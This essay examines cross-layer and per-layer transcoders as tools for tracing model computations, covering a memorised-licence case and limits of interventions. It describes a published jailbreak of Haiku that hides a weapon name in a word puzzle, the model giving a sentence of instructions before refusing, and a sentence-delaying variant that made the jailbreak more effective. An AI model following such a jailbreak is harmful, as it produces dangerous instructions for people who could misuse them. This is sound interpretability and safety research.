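Lindsey and colleagues ran what is probably the most detailed published test of a traced jailbreak. Their prompt hid the name of a weapon in a word puzzle and asked Haiku to solve the puzzle and immediately explain how to make the weapon. Haiku wrote the hidden word, gave a sentence of instructions and then refused to continue. When the researchers asked directly for the same instructions, it refused at once.

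In the graph for the direct request, features for the weapon combined with the word "make" to activate features for making that weapon. Those features then activated features for harmful requests, which promoted a refusal.

On the jailbreak, the graph suggested that Haiku solved the puzzle without representing the hidden word as a whole. Separate features promoted each part of the word, and the parts came together only in the output. A few features related to weapons or refusal fired before Haiku wrote the word, but they were very weak or not specific to harmful requests, and Haiku did not refuse.

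Once the word was in the text, Haiku could have refused, but it restated the request instead. According to the graphs, the next few words came mostly from copying and grammar. The graphs include only active features, so they couldn't show why the refusal features stayed largely inactive. Lindsey and colleagues looked at the activations directly and found that two features related to harmful requests or refusal reached about 30 and 10 per cent of their highest levels on the direct request. They guessed that attention had failed to connect the weapon with the request for instructions.

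After the first sentence, features for harmful requests combined with features for the start of a new sentence to promote the word "However", which began the refusal. The researchers tested these explanations with several interventions.

| Change made in Haiku | Result |
|---|---|
| Activate a feature for making the weapon as soon as the hidden word appears, with attention free to change | Features for harmful requests activated, and Haiku could refuse immediately |
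| Activate more general features for the hidden word | Refusal became more likely, rising from almost zero to 6%, but was never the most likely response |
| Switch off the new-sentence features, with attention frozen | Haiku mostly stopped saying "However" and refused directly |
| Switch off the new-sentence features, with attention free to change | Haiku continued to comply |

The contrast between the first two results supports the guess about the missed connection. To refuse, Haiku needed to represent a request to make the weapon, not just the weapon itself. But the researchers had to set the feature for making the weapon to ten times its later activation, so the experiment doesn't show that a more ordinary activation would have caused a refusal.

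The last two results are more worrying for anyone who relies on the graphs. Removing the new-sentence features led to an immediate refusal when attention was frozen, as it is in the local replacement model, but to further compliance when the model ran normally. An analyst who tested only the frozen version would have wrongly predicted a refusal. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the key mechanism acts through attention and does not appear in their graphs.

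They also tested the explanation without using any features. If Haiku tends to refuse at the start of a new sentence, a prompt that delays the end of the first sentence should delay the refusal. A prompt of this kind made the jailbreak somewhat more effective. This result doesn't depend on the CLT and supports the general idea that sentence boundaries affect refusal, but it doesn't show which internal steps are responsible.

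Lindsey and colleagues don't say how much of the jailbreak's graphs came from error terms, but figures for other prompts suggest the share could be large. Ameisen and colleagues use a replacement score, which measures how much of the influence on the answer can be traced back to the prompt through features alone. On an ordinary sentence about telephone interviews, their score for an 18-layer model was 0.61 with a CLT and 0.37 with PLTs, so even with the CLT, 39 per cent of the influence went through error terms.

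Zenity Labs, the research group of a security company, reports a replacement score of 0.45 on a prompt styled as a prompt injection, an attack that inserts instructions into text a model processes. Completeness, the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features or tokens instead of error terms, was 0.87. The replacement score is lower because a path has to avoid error terms at every step. The test used a different model from the telephone example, so the lower replacement score may have nothing to do with the attack.

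The jailbreak study shows that Haiku can begin to answer a harmful request before its refusal features become strongly active, and that strengthening a particular feature can restore the refusal on that prompt. Other jailbreaks may not work this way, and Lindsey and colleagues expect different jailbreaks to use different mechanisms. Their case studies are also selected successes. They got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the prompts on which the method fails may differ in exactly the ways that matter for safety. They write that finding no problem in a model with their methods would be only modest evidence that the model was safe.

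### Two explanations of a memorised licence

CLTs and PLTs can give different explanations of the same answer, and interventions may help choose between them. The SPAR researchers who built the Boolean network compared public transcoders of both kinds for Gemma 2 2B. They ran 60 prompts: 20 memorised passages, 20 sentences they wrote and 20 random sentences from the internet. For each graph, they added up each layer's positive contributions to the most likely next token.

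With PLTs, the total rose roughly in a straight line from the first layer to the last. With the CLT, nearly all of it came from features in the first two layers. The CLT may be skipping intermediate steps, but even a faithful CLT would attribute more to early layers than PLTs would, because a CLT feature at the first layer can write to layer 20 and the graph counts that contribution under the first layer. Different teams also trained the two sets of transcoders, so the results may partly reflect differences in training.

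The researchers then traced how Gemma completes the MIT licence, a short legal text included with a lot of software. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell" with nearly 100 per cent probability.

In the PLT graph, two groups of late features produced this prediction. One promoted any form of "sell", and the other fired on lists of present-tense verbs and promoted another one. The researchers concluded that Gemma uses its general knowledge of grammar and legal text, with a small correction from memory. In the CLT graph, the main features for "sell" connected almost directly to features for individual words in the first two layers, which suggests that Gemma simply looks up the memorised passage.

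To test the PLT explanation, the researchers steered two of the verb-list features in Gemma with a strength of −0.7, which changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling". They then wrote a fictional licence with a similar list of verbs. The same features fired, and steering again moved the prediction towards forms such as "publishing" and "printing". The features fired as expected in 11 of 20 other texts with lists of present-tense verbs and did not fire in any of 20 control texts. The researchers found no counterpart in the CLT.

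Changing the verb-list features has a consistent effect on Gemma, so they are hard to dismiss as an accident of the PLTs. But these results do not show that Gemma normally needs the features to recall the licence. Pushing against a direction that represents the present tense might turn "sell" into "selling" even if the model had retrieved "sell" from memory. A negative strength also does more than remove the features' contribution, so a better test would set them to zero and check whether "sell" becomes less likely by the amount the PLT graph predicts. The researchers accept that the CLT's account of the licence might be correct and that the intermediate structure might be an artifact of the PLTs.

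A commenter objected that the case might show only that the CLT missed one feature in the middle of the network. The researchers replied that this was their point, since they believe the training loss favors CLTs that miss such features. One missing feature isn't enough to tell whether the cause is systematic, because every transcoder has a limited number of features and will lack some by chance.

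The CLT's error terms could show whether the CLT lacks a PLT feature or bypasses it with a shortcut. Suppose a verb-list feature in the PLT for layer 22 writes a vector v when Gemma reads the licence, and the real MLP also writes v. If the CLT merely lacks the feature, its error at layer 22 should contain most of v. If the error contains almost none of v, CLT features from earlier layers must be writing v directly, skipping the intermediate step. Repeating this test for many PLT features would show which explanation is more common. The researchers did not report such a test.

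### Whether intervention can identify the mechanism

The licence is an example of a more general problem. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that behaviour alone cannot show which mechanism produced it when several mechanisms would produce the same behaviour. Their paper is mainly about a tool that translates a model's activations into English and back, but they apply the argument to cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) too. If researchers call a CLT faithful because its outputs match the original's, they must call every other mechanism with the same outputs equally faithful. The readable parts of the CLT might therefore correspond to nothing in M, even when the outputs match.

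This is a fair objection to output matching, but Ameisen and colleagues also intervene on the original model. In the Dallas experiment, the features came from the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), but the original model produced the answer "Sacramento". If the CLT had misrepresented that model's computation, its predictions would have tended to fail. Šekrst and Geld accept that intervention is a better standard, but they conclude that it reduces the problem without removing it, because researchers can manipulate only the features that the transcoder provides.

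The Boolean network shows how an intervention can seem to confirm the wrong mechanism. On the input 1, −1, 1, −1, one of the CLT's first-layer features writes 1 to e and g, and also writes 1 directly to i. Suppose a researcher removes what this feature writes to the first layer and lets the real second layer run. Then e and g fall to 0, and the real network computes

i = ReLU(0 + 0 + 0 + 0 − 1) = 0

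The CLT's graph has a direct edge from the feature to i, so i should disappear when the feature is turned off, and it does. This appears to confirm the edge, but i disappeared because e and g did. To find the missing step, the researcher would have to compare the CLT's prediction with the original model's output when e and g are set to 0 and the feature stays on. The CLT predicts i = 1, but the original model gives i = 0.

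So an intervention that has the predicted effect favors the traced mechanism only over competitors that predict a different effect. Each such experiment can rule out some candidates, and a mechanism that survives many of them is more credible. But two mechanisms could still predict the same results for every input and intervention that anyone has tried. Šekrst and Geld suggest judging an explanation by how many of its predictions about interventions come true, which treats faithfulness as a matter of degree.

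Interventions also leave some doubt about what a feature means. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that appears whenever a prompt mentions Dallas, Houston or El Paso might stand for Texas, for those three cities or for large southern cities. The swap to "Sacramento" makes Texas the most natural reading on the Dallas prompt, but if another reading is correct, the model could behave differently on other prompts.

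### Why a confirmed mechanism may fail on the next prompt

An intervention usually tests what happens once a feature is active, and provides little evidence about which other prompts will activate it. If researchers had studied only the direct request for the weapon, they could have correctly confirmed every link from the weapon's name to the refusal and still been wrong to conclude that Haiku refuses whenever the name appears. In the jailbreak, the name appeared, but attention did not connect it with the request, and the refusal features stayed weak.

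Even a slightly different prompt can change the outcome. Lindsey and colleagues found that replacing one word of the puzzle with another with the same first letter made Haiku very likely to refuse shortly after writing the hidden word. A new jailbreak may also produce different attention patterns and much larger error terms.

To find out how quickly the evidence weakens, researchers could repeat Ameisen and colleagues' perturbation experiments on jailbreaks and on harmless requests in the same chat format. They should let attention change in M, since freezing it reversed the result in Haiku. If the cosine similarity one layer after a change were 0.8 on harmless requests and 0.4 on jailbreaks, graphs of jailbreaks would be much less trustworthy. Similar figures for both would be encouraging, but only for the kinds of jailbreak tested.
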